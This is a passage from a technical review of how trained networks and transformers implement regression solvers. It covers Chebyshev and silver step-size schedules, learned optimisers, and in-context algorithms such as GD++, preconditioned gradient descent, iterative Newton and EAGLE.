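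These tests support the claim that the first layer makes the data easier to fit, but they do not show that it does so by computing the weights rⱼ, because other transformations would also help gradient descent. The proof needs one head per unknown, or 16 in this test, and the trained networks had at most eight, so they cannot be using exactly the weights from the proof. The evidence that the later layers run gradient descent is even less direct, since Chen, Zhao and Zou rely mainly on earlier work about ordinary regression. Their theory also leaves out the MLPs, where a solver like LISTA-VM would do its soft-thresholding.

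LISTA-VM uses four heads in every layer, whereas Chen, Zhao and Zou found one that mattered in the later layers. This difference is weak evidence against LISTA-VM, because the number of heads depends on details of the set-up. LISTA-VM needs two pairs of heads because ReLU scores cannot be negative and because each row appears twice, once without its measurement. Bai and colleagues need only two heads for an ISTA step, and with linear attention a single head can compute the whole residual correction. One dominant head is therefore compatible with a sparse solver as well as with gradient descent. The special role of the first layer is stronger evidence against LISTA-VM, whose layers all do the same kind of work.

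Later work has not settled the matter for sparse problems. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) trains an estimator to recover sparse vectors at several levels of sparsity and compares its performance with the Lasso's, so this too is a comparison of outputs. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) examines the internals of small trained transformers, but on a simple regression without sparsity. In some training runs, the networks mainly used layer normalisation, which rescales a token's state, to do the division in the least-squares formula. In another run, the network may not have done the division that way, and part of how the networks fit the answer remained unexplained.

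## Whether one layer is one step

Much of the evidence so far comes from matching layers to iterations. Ablin and colleagues compared each LISTA layer with an ISTA step, and Liu and colleagues built a transformer in which every layer runs one step of a solver. Such comparisons can mislead even when every layer is a gradient step. The simplest case is unrolled gradient descent in which training sets only the step sizes. It is like SLISTA without the penalty, and because there is no soft-thresholding, we can work out exactly what the layers do together.

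### Training 25 step sizes

Takabe and Wadayama (2020), in *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step*, trained such a network to recover 300 unknowns from 600 noiseless measurements. With more measurements than unknowns the least-squares solution is unique, so sparsity plays no role. They drew the matrix A at random and kept it fixed. Each layer computes

x(k+1) = x(k) + α(k) Aᵀ(b − Ax(k)),

where the step size α(k) is the layer's only trained number.

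They started with a single layer and added one at a time until the network had 25. Each new layer began with a step size of 0.3, and after adding it they retrained all the step sizes on 500 batches of 200 problems. The loss was the squared distance between the output and the true vector. For comparison, they ran gradient descent with the best constant step, which is 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues of AᵀA.

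By 20 to 25 layers, the trained network's error was falling much more steeply than gradient descent's. The learned step sizes zig-zagged between large and small values instead of settling on one value or shrinking steadily. The same pattern had already appeared in a trained version of ISTA, and the usual theory of step sizes did not explain it.

### How two steps cooperate

The explanation starts from the error, the difference between the current estimate and the true vector. Because b is A times the true vector, a gradient step multiplies the error by the matrix I − α(k)AᵀA. Along an eigenvector of AᵀA, this just multiplies the error by the number 1 − α(k)h, where h is the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is also the curvature of the squared error in that direction, so a large h means a steep direction. After T layers the error along that direction has been multiplied by

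p(h) = (1 − α(1)h)(1 − α(2)h) … (1 − α(T)h).

This is a polynomial p of degree T in the curvature h, and it equals 1 at h = 0. A step of size α removes the error at curvature 1/α, so choosing the step sizes sets the polynomial's zeros. The best step sizes for the worst case minimize the largest value of |p(h)| over the range of curvatures.

With two layers and curvatures from 1 to 9, the best constant step is 0.2, which multiplies the error by 0.8 at curvature 1 and by −0.8 at curvature 9. Two such steps multiply it by 0.64 at both ends. If the steps can differ, they multiply the error at curvature h by a quadratic polynomial in h whose zeros are the reciprocals of the steps. Placing the zeros at 5 − 4cos 45° = 2.17 and 5 + 4cos 45° = 7.83 gives steps of 0.460 and 0.128 and the polynomial (h² − 10h + 17)/17.

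| Curvature | Step 0.460 alone | Step 0.128 alone | Both steps | Two steps of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.872 | 0.471 | 0.64 |
| 5 | −1.302 | 0.361 | −0.471 | 0 |
| 9 | −3.144 | −0.150 | 0.471 | 0.64 |

The long step makes good progress in the flat direction but more than triples the error in the steep one. The short step then removes 85% of that error. Together, the two steps multiply the error by at most 0.471. Reducing the error to one millionth of its starting value takes 62 constant steps of 0.2, or 38 steps that alternate between 0.460 and 0.128.

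No other pair does better. A better polynomial would have to lie below this one at curvature 1, above it at 5 and below it again at 9, so the difference between the two would be zero somewhere between 1 and 5 and again between 5 and 9. Both polynomials equal 1 at curvature 0, so the difference is zero there too. That would give the difference three zeros, but a quadratic has at most two unless it is zero everywhere.

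The same argument works for any number of layers. The best polynomials are rescaled Chebyshev polynomials, a classical family whose members swing back and forth between equal extremes. With smallest curvature a and largest curvature c, the steps for T layers are

α(t) = 1 / [ (c + a)/2 + ((c − a)/2) cos((2t + 1)π/(2T)) ], for t = 0, …, T − 1.

For a large random matrix with twice as many measurements as unknowns, as in the 25-layer experiment, the curvatures range from about 0.17 to 5.83. After 25 steps, gradient descent with the best constant step size leaves up to 23% of the error, while Chebyshev steps leave at most 0.035%. As the number of layers grows, the Chebyshev convergence rate approaches the best rate that any method using only gradients can guarantee. Momentum methods also reach this rate.

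Altschuler and Parrilo (2026), in *Stepsize Hedging*, trace these step sizes to a 1953 paper by Young. They describe mixing short and long steps as hedging, because short steps make too little progress when the objective is flat and long steps overshoot when it is steep.

### What a test on single layers would conclude

The two-column example can show how bad an intermediate estimate can look. Without the penalty, the task is to recover (1, 0) from the measurement (1, 0), and the curvatures are 1.6 and 0.4. A two-layer network can use one step size for each curvature, 1/0.4 = 2.5 and 1/1.6 = 0.625.

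With the long step first, the network moves from (0, 0) to (2.5, 1.5). Its distance from the true code rises from 1 to 2.12, and half the squared error of the fit rises from 0.5 to 3.6. The second layer then outputs exactly (1, 0). With the short step first, the intermediate estimate is (0.625, 0.375), which looks like progress, and the second layer again outputs (1, 0). The two networks return the same output for every measurement because multiplying by I − 2.5AᵀA and I − 0.625AᵀA gives the same result in either order.

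Each layer of the long-first network is a gradient step, and the block of layers is a method that Young described in 1953. A researcher who didn't know where the network came from might check it layer by layer against gradient descent with a constant step. The first layer would fail the check because it makes the estimate worse, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network does not run gradient descent. The short-first network would come much closer to passing, although it computes the same function.

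Whether one layer is one step depends on what counts as a step. Every layer in these networks has the form of a gradient step, but not every layer makes progress, and the kth layer doesn't do the job of the kth iteration of some standard method, since the order of the layers is arbitrary. A better test treats all T layers as one block and measures how much of the error at each curvature remains at the end. Takabe and Wadayama did this when they compared the learned steps with the Chebyshev steps.

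### Where learned steps and Chebyshev steps differ

For that comparison, Takabe and Wadayama used 300 unknowns and 1,200 measurements, which puts the curvatures between about 1 and 9. They trained networks of 6 and 15 layers five times each, with a new matrix and random seed for every run. The learned steps, sorted by size, agreed closely across runs. They were also close to the Chebyshev steps, especially the small ones.

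The larger learned steps did not match the Chebyshev steps exactly, and the match was worse with 6 layers than with 15. With 6 layers, the learned steps left at most 0.074 of any error component, compared with 0.262 for the best constant step and 0.029 for the Chebyshev steps.

Training minimises the average squared error, whereas Chebyshev steps minimise the worst case, so the learned steps left less error at curvatures shared by many eigenvalues and more at the rare ones. *Theoretical Interpretation of Learned Step Size in Deep-Unfolded Gradient Descent* (Takabe and Wadayama, 2020), an earlier version of the work, proves that the worst-case factor is at most a constant times the square root of the total squared error, because the average includes the worst direction. Driving the loss towards zero therefore forces the worst case down too, but when the loss is merely small, the worst case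 can still be larger than necessary.

A short calculation shows how far apart the two goals are. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix like this one follow a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. If the starting error is equally likely to point in any direction, averaging over that curve gives the following results for two layers:

| Two steps | Squared error left on average | Worst-case factor |
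|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.64 |
| Chebyshev, 0.128 and 0.460 | 10.0% | 0.471 |
| Best on average, 1/7 and 1/3 | 4.8% | 0.571 |

With two layers, the Chebyshev steps do worse on average than the constant step, so training for average performance would not favor them. For T layers, the steps that are best on average are the reciprocals of 5 + 4cos(tπ/(T + 1)), with t running from 1 to T. With 6 layers, the smallest of these is 0.116 and the smallest Chebyshev step is 0.113, but the largest are further apart, at 0.72 and 0.88 respectively. With 15 layers, the largest are 0.93 and 0.98. The trained networks show the same pattern. Their small steps agree well with the Chebyshev steps, their large steps agree less well, and the gap is smaller in deeper networks. The predicted worst-case factor for 6 layers is 0.082, close to the measured 0.074.

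The learned schedule is probably the best one for its own training loss, while Chebyshev steps are similar but optimal for a different goal. At 15 layers, the learned steps gave a slightly lower average error than the Chebyshev steps, but they did worse when each block was run repeatedly.

The zig-zag has a separate cause, the training procedure. The order of the steps does not affect the final error, so the same step sizes can appear in many equally good orders, and training determines which one appears. Takabe and Wadayama varied the starting value of the new step size in the second stage of training and found that the pair of step sizes converged to different points. They then ordered the Chebyshev steps by imitating incremental training, and for 11 layers the result matched the learned zig-zag, including its order. The alternation therefore results from how they trained the network, and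 a researcher could learn little from it about the algorithm the network runs.

### Costs that are not quadratic

All of this relies on constant curvature. If the curvature varies, the error along a direction is no longer multiplied by a fixed number at each step, and the polynomial no longer describes it. Altschuler and Parrilo point out that Chebyshev steps can then make gradient descent diverge, and that the order of the steps matters. Until recently, nobody had proved that any choice of step sizes could improve on the textbook rate for general convex functions.

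Altschuler gave the first such proof in 2018, for two steps. Suppose the curvature stays between m and M everywhere, and let S = √(M² + (M − m)²). The best two steps are 2/(m + S) followed by 2/(2M + m − S), and together they multiply the error by at most (S − M)/(2m + S − M). For curvatures between 1 and 9, the steps are 0.153 and 0.287, and the factor is 0.603, compared with 0.64 for taking the best constant step twice. Chebyshev steps improve more on a quadratic, because this guarantee has to cover many more functions. The pair still reduces the error even though the step of 0.287 alone can multiply it by −1.59.

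For longer runs, Altschuler and Parrilo introduced the silver schedule, named after the silver ratio, 1 + √2. For a largest curvature of 1, it begins 1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2, 1.41. Each extension repeats the schedule with a longer step between the two copies. The long steps become rarer and much longer, and the 32nd step is about 35. At curvature 1, that step alone multiplies the error by −34. Even so, the schedule reduces the number of steps needed for an accuracy of ε from about 1/ε to about 1/ε^0.786. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of one millionth takes about 52,000 steps instead of a million, compared with about a thousand for momentum.

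Textbook proofs for gradient descent bound the progress of each step and add up the bounds. According to Altschuler and Parrilo, no proof of this kind can show a benefit from varying the step size. *Generalization of Silver Stepsize Schedule to Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes the silver schedule as guaranteeing a net decrease only over blocks whose length is a power of two, and allowing temporary increases within a block. Mathematicians who study gradient descent have thus had to stop treating the single step as the unit of progress, for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

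*Accelerated Concatenation of Stepsize Schedules for Smooth Strongly Convex Gradient Descent* (2026) builds long schedules by joining shorter blocks and recovers the silver schedule at every length that is a power of two. It also proves a separate bound on the size of the final gradient when the schedule is reversed. On a quadratic, reversing the steps would not change the final iterate.

Altschuler and Parrilo conjectured that no step-size schedule fixed in advance can beat the silver rate. Two papers claim to settle much of this question: *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent* (2026) for smooth convex functions, and *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (2026) for functions whose curvature also has a positive lower bound. If they are right, a network that learns only a fixed list of step sizes cannot match momentum in the worst case over such functions. It can still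 beat the silver rate on the problems it was trained on.

Kawamura and Takabe (2024), in *Accelerating Convergence of Stein Variational Gradient Descent via Deep Unfolding*, compared learned steps with Chebyshev steps on a non-quadratic problem. Stein variational gradient descent moves a set of points until they resemble samples from a target distribution. They unrolled ten iterations and trained either ten free step sizes or only the two curvature limits in the Chebyshev formula. On a mixture of two bell curves, the free steps took about 20 iterations to reach a given accuracy and the Chebyshev steps about 30, while a fixed step took about 200. The Chebyshev steps also worked better in reverse order. The Chebyshev formula thus achieved most of the speedup with two learned numbers, but the free steps were faster and followed a schedule the formula could not produce.

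### Steps with thresholding

ISTA lies between these cases. As long as no coefficient reaches zero or changes sign, soft-thresholding only subtracts a constant, and the order of the layers makes no difference. In the two-column example with the penalty λ = 0.1 restored, two ISTA steps of sizes 0.625 and 2.5 applied to the measurement (1, 0) give the coefficients (0.9375, 0) in either order. For the measurement (0.8, −0.6), the order matters because the first layer sets the second coefficient to zero. The output is (1.094, −0.406) with the short step first and (1.094, −0.594) with the long step first. The Lasso solution for this measurement is (1, −0.5).

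Once the set of non-zero coefficients stops changing, the reasoning for quadratics applies again. Takabe and Wadayama used this to speed up ISTA without any training. They scaled each ISTA step by a factor that cycles through eight Chebyshev values, making some steps longer than usual and others shorter. On problems with 512 unknowns and 256 noisy measurements, the modified ISTA took 250 to 300 iterations to reach the error that plain ISTA reached after 3,000, which is about as fast as FISTA. Their theory covers only the neighbourhood of the solution and assumes a symmetry that ISTA lacks, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the method than the proof is. The theory also bounds the error only at the end of each cycle, and in several of their other experiments the error rose and fell within the cycle.

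The zig-zag that Nagahisa and colleagues found in ISTA's learned step sizes may also partly reflect the training procedure, because they too trained incrementally. It would be risky to interpret each long step on its own, or to call a layer faulty because its step is longer than 1/L.

The same experiments included a version of iterative hard thresholding that sets small coefficients to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Its learned steps tended to be longer than 1/L whether the network trained on the original objective or on the true vectors. Nagahisa and colleagues suggest that long steps help the estimate escape from poor local minima. If so, a layer that temporarily raises the objective may be the most useful one in the network, although they did not test this directly. The threshold, √(2λα), also depends on the step size α, so a step four times as long doubles the threshold. A researcher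 therefore cannot attribute the effect of a long step to the gradient alone.

### Optimisers learned from scratch

Unrolled networks take their updates from a source algorithm, but the networks studied in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) do not. They are learned optimisers, which replace the update rule used to train other models. Each is a recurrent network that receives the gradient of one parameter, updates an internal state and outputs a change to that parameter. The researchers trained a separate optimiser on each of four tasks: linear regression, the Rosenbrock function (a standard two-variable test function with a curved valley), a small classifier with 8,577 parameters, and an image classifier with 82,250. Each learned optimiser reached a lower average loss over the run than the versions of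 momentum, RMSProp and Adam that the researchers had tuned for the same task.

One way to study an optimiser is to fix its internal state and plot its output against the gradient. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line through zero whose slope is the step size. Clipping, which limits the effect of large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and RMSProp changes its slope.

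The second tool looks for fixed points, states that the network does not leave when the gradient is zero. Near a fixed point, a linear function approximates the network well, and the eigenvalues of that function show how quickly the effect of past gradients fades. In a momentum method, these eigenvalues are the constants that set how much of the previous step carries over to the next.

These tools revealed momentum, clipping and step-size schedules in the trained networks. On the Rosenbrock function, one eigenvalue dominated, and its direction in the internal state shifted the line in the first plot just as momentum does. In some of the learned optimisers, this eigenvalue equalled the best hand-tuned momentum constant, and they performed the same as momentum. Two of the networks, trained on regression and image classification, changed their step size over time even when they received no gradient.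 The networks also took smaller steps after large gradients. RMSProp has a similar effect, but its mechanism is different. In these networks, large gradients pull the internal state towards regions where the line is flatter.

Each application of the recurrent network is one step by construction, but looking at a step in isolation would be misleading here too. A network with momentum moves a parameter even when the current gradient is zero, which makes sense as gradient descent only when the internal state is included. Fast convergence would not show that a network uses momentum, either. On a least-squares problem whose largest curvature was 88 times its smallest, Takabe and Wadayama found that a cycle of 16 Chebyshev steps, which carries no memory, converged about as fast as momentum.

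The list of mechanisms is also an incomplete account of the computation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed only the best optimiser for each task. When training the image classifier, the learned optimiser used different step sizes for different layers and kinds of parameter, but they stress that this is a correlation and that the optimiser may be responding to something else. They also say they don't fully understand how the mechanisms work together, and suggest distilling them into a simpler optimiser. Comparing that optimiser with the original would show how much of the original's behaviour the mechanisms explain.

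## Whether the update read from the weights is a known algorithm

Comparing outputs does not show which algorithm a network runs, and comparing single layers with single iterations can mislead. Some researchers have therefore tried to read the update from the weights or the layer states. Most of this work concerns in-context least squares, which is the same prompt task as in-context sparse recovery but with an x that is not sparse. The researchers have called what they found gradient descent, GD++, preconditioned gradient descent, Newton's method and EAGLE. All of these can be written as

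x(k+1) = x(k) + P(k) Aᵀ(b − Ax(k)),

and the names differ mainly in what the matrix P(k) is allowed to depend on. P(k) is called a preconditioner because a good one evens out the directions in which progress is fast or slow.

### Gradient descent on the measurements

In plain gradient descent, P(k) is just a step size. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, give weights with which one layer of linear attention takes one such step. LISTA-VM stores an estimate of x in every token, but here a token holds only a row of A and its measurement, and the layer changes the measurement. The rows serve as queries and keys and the measurements as values, so with step size α the list of measurements becomes

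b − αAAᵀb.

This is the residual after one gradient step from x = 0. In the two-column example with α = 0.625, the measurements (1, 0) become (0.15, −0.3), which is the residual of the estimate (0.625, 0.375). The next layer does the same to this residual, so a stack of layers takes successive gradient steps. The query token's measurement slot starts at zero and accumulates the negative of the prediction, so the network flips the sign to get the answer.

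To see whether training finds these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on noiseless problems with ten examples and ten unknowns. Its predictions, and the way they changed with the query row, agreed closely with one gradient step with the best step size. A layer can double its values and halve its keys without changing its output, so only products of the weight matrices can be compared. After one correction for scale, these products had the constructed form. A network with weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones also had the same loss as either. This is strong evidence that training finds gradient descent, because nothing in the random starting weights favoured it.

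### GD++ also changes the rows

With more layers, the trained networks beat the same number of gradient steps. The reason is that a layer can also update the rows of A, by replacing A with

A − cAAᵀA.

The effect is visible in the singular values of A, which measure how strongly A stretches vectors along its principal directions. Their squares are the curvatures. The update turns a singular value σ into σ − cσ³. With c = 0.5, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.5, while one of 0.1 becomes 0.0995. Their ratio falls from 10 to about 5, and the ratio of the curvatures falls from 100 to about 25. The number of steps gradient descent needs is roughly proportional to the ratio of the curvatures, so the next layer has an easier problem.

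The layer changes the query row in the same way as the rows of A. This doesn't affect the answer, because multiplying all the rows and the query by one invertible matrix changes x but not the least-squares prediction. Changing the rows only helps later layers, which explains why a single-layer network learns plain gradient descent.

Von Oswald and colleagues named this method GD++. The evidence that trained networks use it gets weaker as the networks get deeper. For a network that applies one layer twice, the trained weights matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights still worked, as before. For five layers with separate weights, GD++ with ten tuned numbers (two per layer) matched the network's predictions almost perfectly, but averaging worked only for some random seeds. They think a change of scale in one layer can compensate for a change in another, which would make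 the weights harder to compare. A 12-layer network with MLPs and four heads also resembled GD++, but only in its outputs.

They also tested ordinary softmax attention on one gradient step. Before normalisation, a small score z contributes about 1 + z to a softmax weight, and the 1 adds an unwanted average of all the values. Two heads can cancel this average if one subtracts what the other adds. In a trained layer with two heads, the unwanted entries of the two weight matrices had nearly opposite signs. This layer came much closer to gradient descent than a single softmax head did, but it did not reach gradient descent's loss. The weights of softmax networks give some support to reading a layer as a gradient step, but less than the weights of linear networks do.

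### A preconditioner stored in the weights

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, asked which weights minimise the training loss. Their most complete theorem covers one layer of linear attention, with rows drawn from a normal distribution and the entries of x independent with variance 1. The best layer takes a single preconditioned gradient step. In a direction where the rows have variance v, its step size (for a gradient averaged over the n examples) is

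1 / ( v(n+1)/n + V/n ),

where V is the sum of the variances over all directions. Suppose there are 20 examples and five directions with variances 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. The step is about 0.82 where the variance is 1 and 4.3 where it is 0.0625. Exact inverses of the variances would be 1 and 16. The best layer holds back in the weak direction because 20 examples give an unreliable picture of it, and with more examples the term V/n fades away.

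This preconditioner is stored in the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Training adapts it to the distribution of training problems, as with M in LISTA-VM, while GD++ computes its correction from the rows in the prompt.

For deeper networks, the result is weaker and relies on restrictions. Ahn and colleagues force most blocks of the weight matrices to zero, so that a layer can change the measurements but not the rows. They prove that any network of this form runs preconditioned gradient descent, whatever values the remaining blocks take. The form of the algorithm is therefore built in, as in an unrolled network, and training determines only the preconditioner. They then show that some preconditioners that are multiples of the inverse covariance of the rows make the gradient of the training loss zero or arbitrarily small. The loss can have several such points, and they need not be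 minima.

Their experiment fills part of this gap. They trained three-layer networks on problems with five unknowns, and the learned preconditioners approached multiples of the inverse covariance as the loss fell almost to zero. The preconditioners did not move closer to multiples of the identity, which plain gradient descent would have needed. When the layers could also change the rows, the networks learned the row update of GD++ as well. When all directions have equal variance, the combined method is exactly GD++. The learned gradient steps grew from layer to layer, which makes sense if each layer makes the curvatures smaller and more even for the next.

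Like M, a stored preconditioner cannot adapt to a covariance that changes from prompt to prompt, so training on data with such a covariance can distinguish the two algorithms.

### Newton's method, from the errors of each layer

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used such data with networks closer to real language models. They trained a GPT-2 architecture with 12 layers, eight heads and softmax attention on problems with 20 unknowns and up to 40 examples. They argue that the trained model behaves much more like iterative Newton (the Newton–Schulz method) than gradient descent.

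Iterative Newton estimates the inverse of S = AᵀA by repeating M ← 2M − MSM, and then multiplies the result by Aᵀb. With a single curvature, S = 4, the inverse is 0.25. Starting from a guess of 0.1, the method gives 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. The relative errors, including that of the starting guess, are 0.6, 0.36, 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003, and each after the first is the square of the one before.

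The networks have no obvious place for M, so Fu and colleagues did not look for it in the weights. They froze the network and trained a new linear readout on the state after each layer, which gave 12 sets of predictions. They then compared the errors of each set with those of Newton's method and gradient descent to find the number of steps of each method that matched best. They repeated this with weight vectors fitted to the predictions. Between the third and ninth layers, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth.

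The data's variance differed by a factor of 100 between directions, and those directions were redrawn for each prompt. The network matched about 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. A stored preconditioner cannot explain this, so the network must have corrected for each prompt's curvature separately.

The similarity scores distinguish the methods less well than the number of steps needed for the best match, which depends on how fast each method converges. Each score compares the errors at every prompt length. With fewer than 20 examples, even exact least squares makes large errors, because part of x is undetermined. Every method that approaches the same least-squares solution shares those errors, so the scores are bound to be high for many methods.

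Even so, convergence speed identifies a class of methods but not a particular one. BFGS, which estimates the inverse curvature from successive gradients, matched the layers as steadily as Newton's method did. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. A retrained readout also shows only what can be extracted from a layer, which the network itself may never use as an estimate.

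They also proved that a transformer whose ReLU attention covers the whole prompt can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. With 12 layers, this construction completes four iterations. The trained network matched about 21, so it evidently used a different algorithm or ran Newton's method more efficiently.

The two lines of work began to converge after Fu and colleagues released the first version of their paper. According to them, Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate iterative Newton by implicitly approximating the inverse. The row update of GD++ works this way.

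Vladymyrov and colleagues also trained linear transformers on regression with varying noise, and reverse-engineered an update with momentum and a rescaling that depends on the noise level. Linear attention can do such rescaling simply, by using the measurements as queries, keys and values at once. The layer then multiplies each residual by a constant times the sum of all squared residuals, which mainly reflects the noise once most of the signal has been fitted.

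### EAGLE, from trained weights to an update

The most detailed attempt to turn weights into an algorithm is Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*. Their task is to fill in a missing block of a matrix:

| | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | A | C |
| Queries | B | D (hidden) |

In regression terms, C holds the measurements and B the query rows, and the network has to predict D. The usual setting has two queries and 18 examples, each example with 18 inputs and two outputs, so D has four entries. The full matrix has rank 10, meaning all 20 rows are combinations of 10 of them. At this rank, the visible blocks determine D exactly if there is no noise. Lutz and colleagues added a little noise to half of the training matrices. They trained linear-attention networks without MLPs for 20,000 steps on fresh batches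 of 1,024 matrices.

They simplified the trained network in stages and checked the validation loss as they went. Reducing the heads from eight to one per layer made little difference. The remaining head has two relevant weight products, one for queries and keys and one for values and outputs, each with 20 rows and 20 columns. Both were almost diagonal. Lutz and colleagues set small entries to zero and replaced the rest with a few shared values, which cut the 800 numbers per layer to three. Multiplying out the attention formula then gave an update they call EAGLE (Emergent Algorithm for Global Low-rank Estimation):

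A ← A − (η/‖A‖²) AAᵀA, and B ← B − (η/‖A‖²) BAᵀA,

C ← C − (γ/‖A‖²) AAᵀC, and D ← D + (γ/‖A‖²) BAᵀC.

Here ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A, and η and γ are constants. The top line evens out the singular values and the bottom line takes a gradient step. (The algorithm box in the paper has a minus sign in the update of D, which would produce minus the prediction. The proof in the appendix uses a plus.)

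They tested the extracted update by running it alongside the transformer and comparing the full state after each of four layers. The mean squared difference per entry was 0.00024, 0.00053, 0.00037 and 0.00022. The largest of these is about half a percent of the mean square of the input matrix's entries, which is about 0.1. The relative differences are larger in later layers because the layers shrink A and C. Comparing full states is still a much stricter test than comparing final errors.

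Lutz and colleagues found the same update in two restricted kinds of network. In one, each head could read only the data of one of three imaginary machines. The heads learned to share only their updates to C and D, although the setup did not require them to share so little. Training worked in this setting only after Lutz and colleagues transposed each machine's data.

In the other, Lutz and colleagues limited the queries and keys to five dimensions. The weights then projected A onto a few directions that looked random, and the update ran on the projected matrix. The differences between network and algorithm were smallest here, at most 0.000014. Part of the reason may be that they took the projection from the weights, so this version of the algorithm copies many more numbers from the network. The match is also looser because EAGLE uses one projection where the network has two, and the network's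 two differed by 28% after rescaling.

### Why the method converges so fast

The two-column example shows what the row update adds. Here η = 1/3 and γ = 1, the values Lutz and colleagues use in their convergence proof. The query row is (1, 0), which selects the first coefficient, so the right answer is 1. As before, the ideal gradient step is 0.625 in the steep direction and 2.5 in the flat one.

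| Layer | Effective step in the flat direction | EAGLE's prediction | Gradient descent, step 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.802 | 0.719 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 0.952 | 0.789 |
| 4 | 2.38 | 0.998 | 0.842 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.000 | 0.881 |

The effective step in the steep direction stays at 0.625. In the general formula, P(k) starts as a multiple of the identity and approaches the inverse of AᵀA. Fixed schedules, including Chebyshev steps, use curvatures known in advance, whereas EAGLE computes its correction from A.

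Choosing η = 1/3 makes the convergence second-order. Measured in units of the largest curvature, the update turns a curvature h into h(1 − ηh)². The slope of this function at h = 1 is (1 − η)(1 − 3η), which is zero when η = 1/3, so a curvature slightly below the largest moves much closer to it. In the example, the smaller curvature goes from 0.25 of the larger one to 0.47, 0.75, 0.951 and 0.998. Lutz and colleagues prove that the number of layers needed grows only as the logarithm of the ratio of curvatures plus a double logarithm of the accuracy.

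If we rescale A after each step so that its largest singular value is 1 again, the top line of EAGLE becomes

A ← ½(3I − AAᵀ)A.

Lutz and colleagues identify this update as the Newton–Schulz iteration, but it is not the formula that Fu and colleagues give under that name. Fu and colleagues' formula converges to the inverse of S. This update pushes every non-zero singular value to 1, so if A has full column rank, it converges to A times the inverse square root of AᵀA. The same inverse square root is applied to the query, and multiplying the two parts gives the full inverse. Both iterations converge quadratically, but calling both "Newton" obscures the fact that they compute different matrices.

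The two trained networks also cannot make the same update in each layer. Each Newton iteration roughly doubles the degree of the polynomial in S, so three iterations multiply it by about eight, while one layer of linear attention can at most triple it. GPT-2 could do more in a layer only because of its softmax and MLP.

EAGLE needs fewer layers, but not necessarily less arithmetic. Lutz and colleagues report that it takes about 100 times fewer iterations than conjugate gradients, a standard solver, when A's largest singular value is 10,000 times its smallest. But each EAGLE iteration multiplies matrices together, which for their 240-by-240 matrices takes on the order of 240 times as much arithmetic as multiplying a matrix by a vector. The extra arithmetic matters less for a transformer, because attention compares every pair of tokens anyway.

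### The constant close to one

The values extracted from the weights were about η = 1 and γ = 1.9, rather than 1/3 and 1. At first, η = 1 looks like a mistake, because a singular value equal to ‖A‖ would become ‖A‖ − ‖A‖³/‖A‖² = 0, and the layer would erase the strongest direction of A.

This is because a trained weight is a fixed number, so this network cannot divide by the norm of the matrix in its prompt. Lutz and colleagues found that the learned constants match the largest norm typically seen in a training batch. Most matrices have a smaller norm. For a matrix whose squared norm is a third of the largest squared norm, η = 1 in the network's units is η = 1/3 in the matrix's own units, which is the value in the proof.

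Von Oswald and colleagues extracted the GD++ constant from networks trained with 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples, and measured the largest curvature across 10,000 problems for each number of examples. Multiplying the constant by the largest curvature gives 0.82, 0.76, 0.61 and 0.50. GD++ erases a direction when this product equals 1, so it would erase none in the problems they sampled. With 25 examples, the curvatures ranged from 0.097 to 7.7, and the learned constant would reduce the ratio of largest to smallest from 80 to about 16.

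The value of γ has a similar explanation. If the squared norm is measured relative to the batch maximum, a gradient step multiplies the residual in the steepest direction by 1 − γ times the squared norm. At γ = 1.9, this factor is −0.9 for the matrix with the largest norm in the batch, which is only just within the range where the residual shrinks. The residual grows if the squared norm is more than about 5% above the maximum. Lutz and colleagues saw occasional spikes in the training loss, typically when ‖A‖ was unusually large, and interpret them as failures of the learned solver to converge.

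The reported constants can't be exact in every layer, though. When η = 1, any curvature between 0.2 and 0.5 of the maximum ends up within 16% of the new ceiling, which is 4/27 of the old maximum. Many matrices would therefore enter the second layer with curvatures close to the new maximum, and a constant of exactly 1 there would nearly erase directions the network still needs. The learned constants presumably leave more slack than the rounded ones.

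So the algorithm in the convergence proof differs slightly from the one in the network. The algorithm in the proof divides by the actual norm of each matrix, which Lutz and colleagues computed with a separate procedure in their numerical tests. The guarantee holds for every matrix, but the network has fixed constants that work for matrices like those in training. Lutz and colleagues call the update "parameter-free", which fits the cleaned-up version better than the trained one.

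### A known family or a new algorithm

Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that EAGLE with one query and one output is the same update as GD++, but they reject the older name for two reasons. First, they argue that gradient descent searches for a parameter, while the transformer is given no information that one exists. Second, they say that the GD++ reading separates a preconditioning phase from a gradient step, whereas the trained network does both in every layer.

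Neither reason is very strong. In their appendix, they rewrite EAGLE as an explicit gradient step on a parameter, using the changed A and B at each layer, and state that it gives the same predictions. The GD++ construction in the appendix of von Oswald and colleagues already changes the rows and takes the gradient step in the same layer, with a single head. A stronger argument for a new name is that readers who hear "gradient descent" will expect badly conditioned problems to need many more layers, which is not true of GD++.

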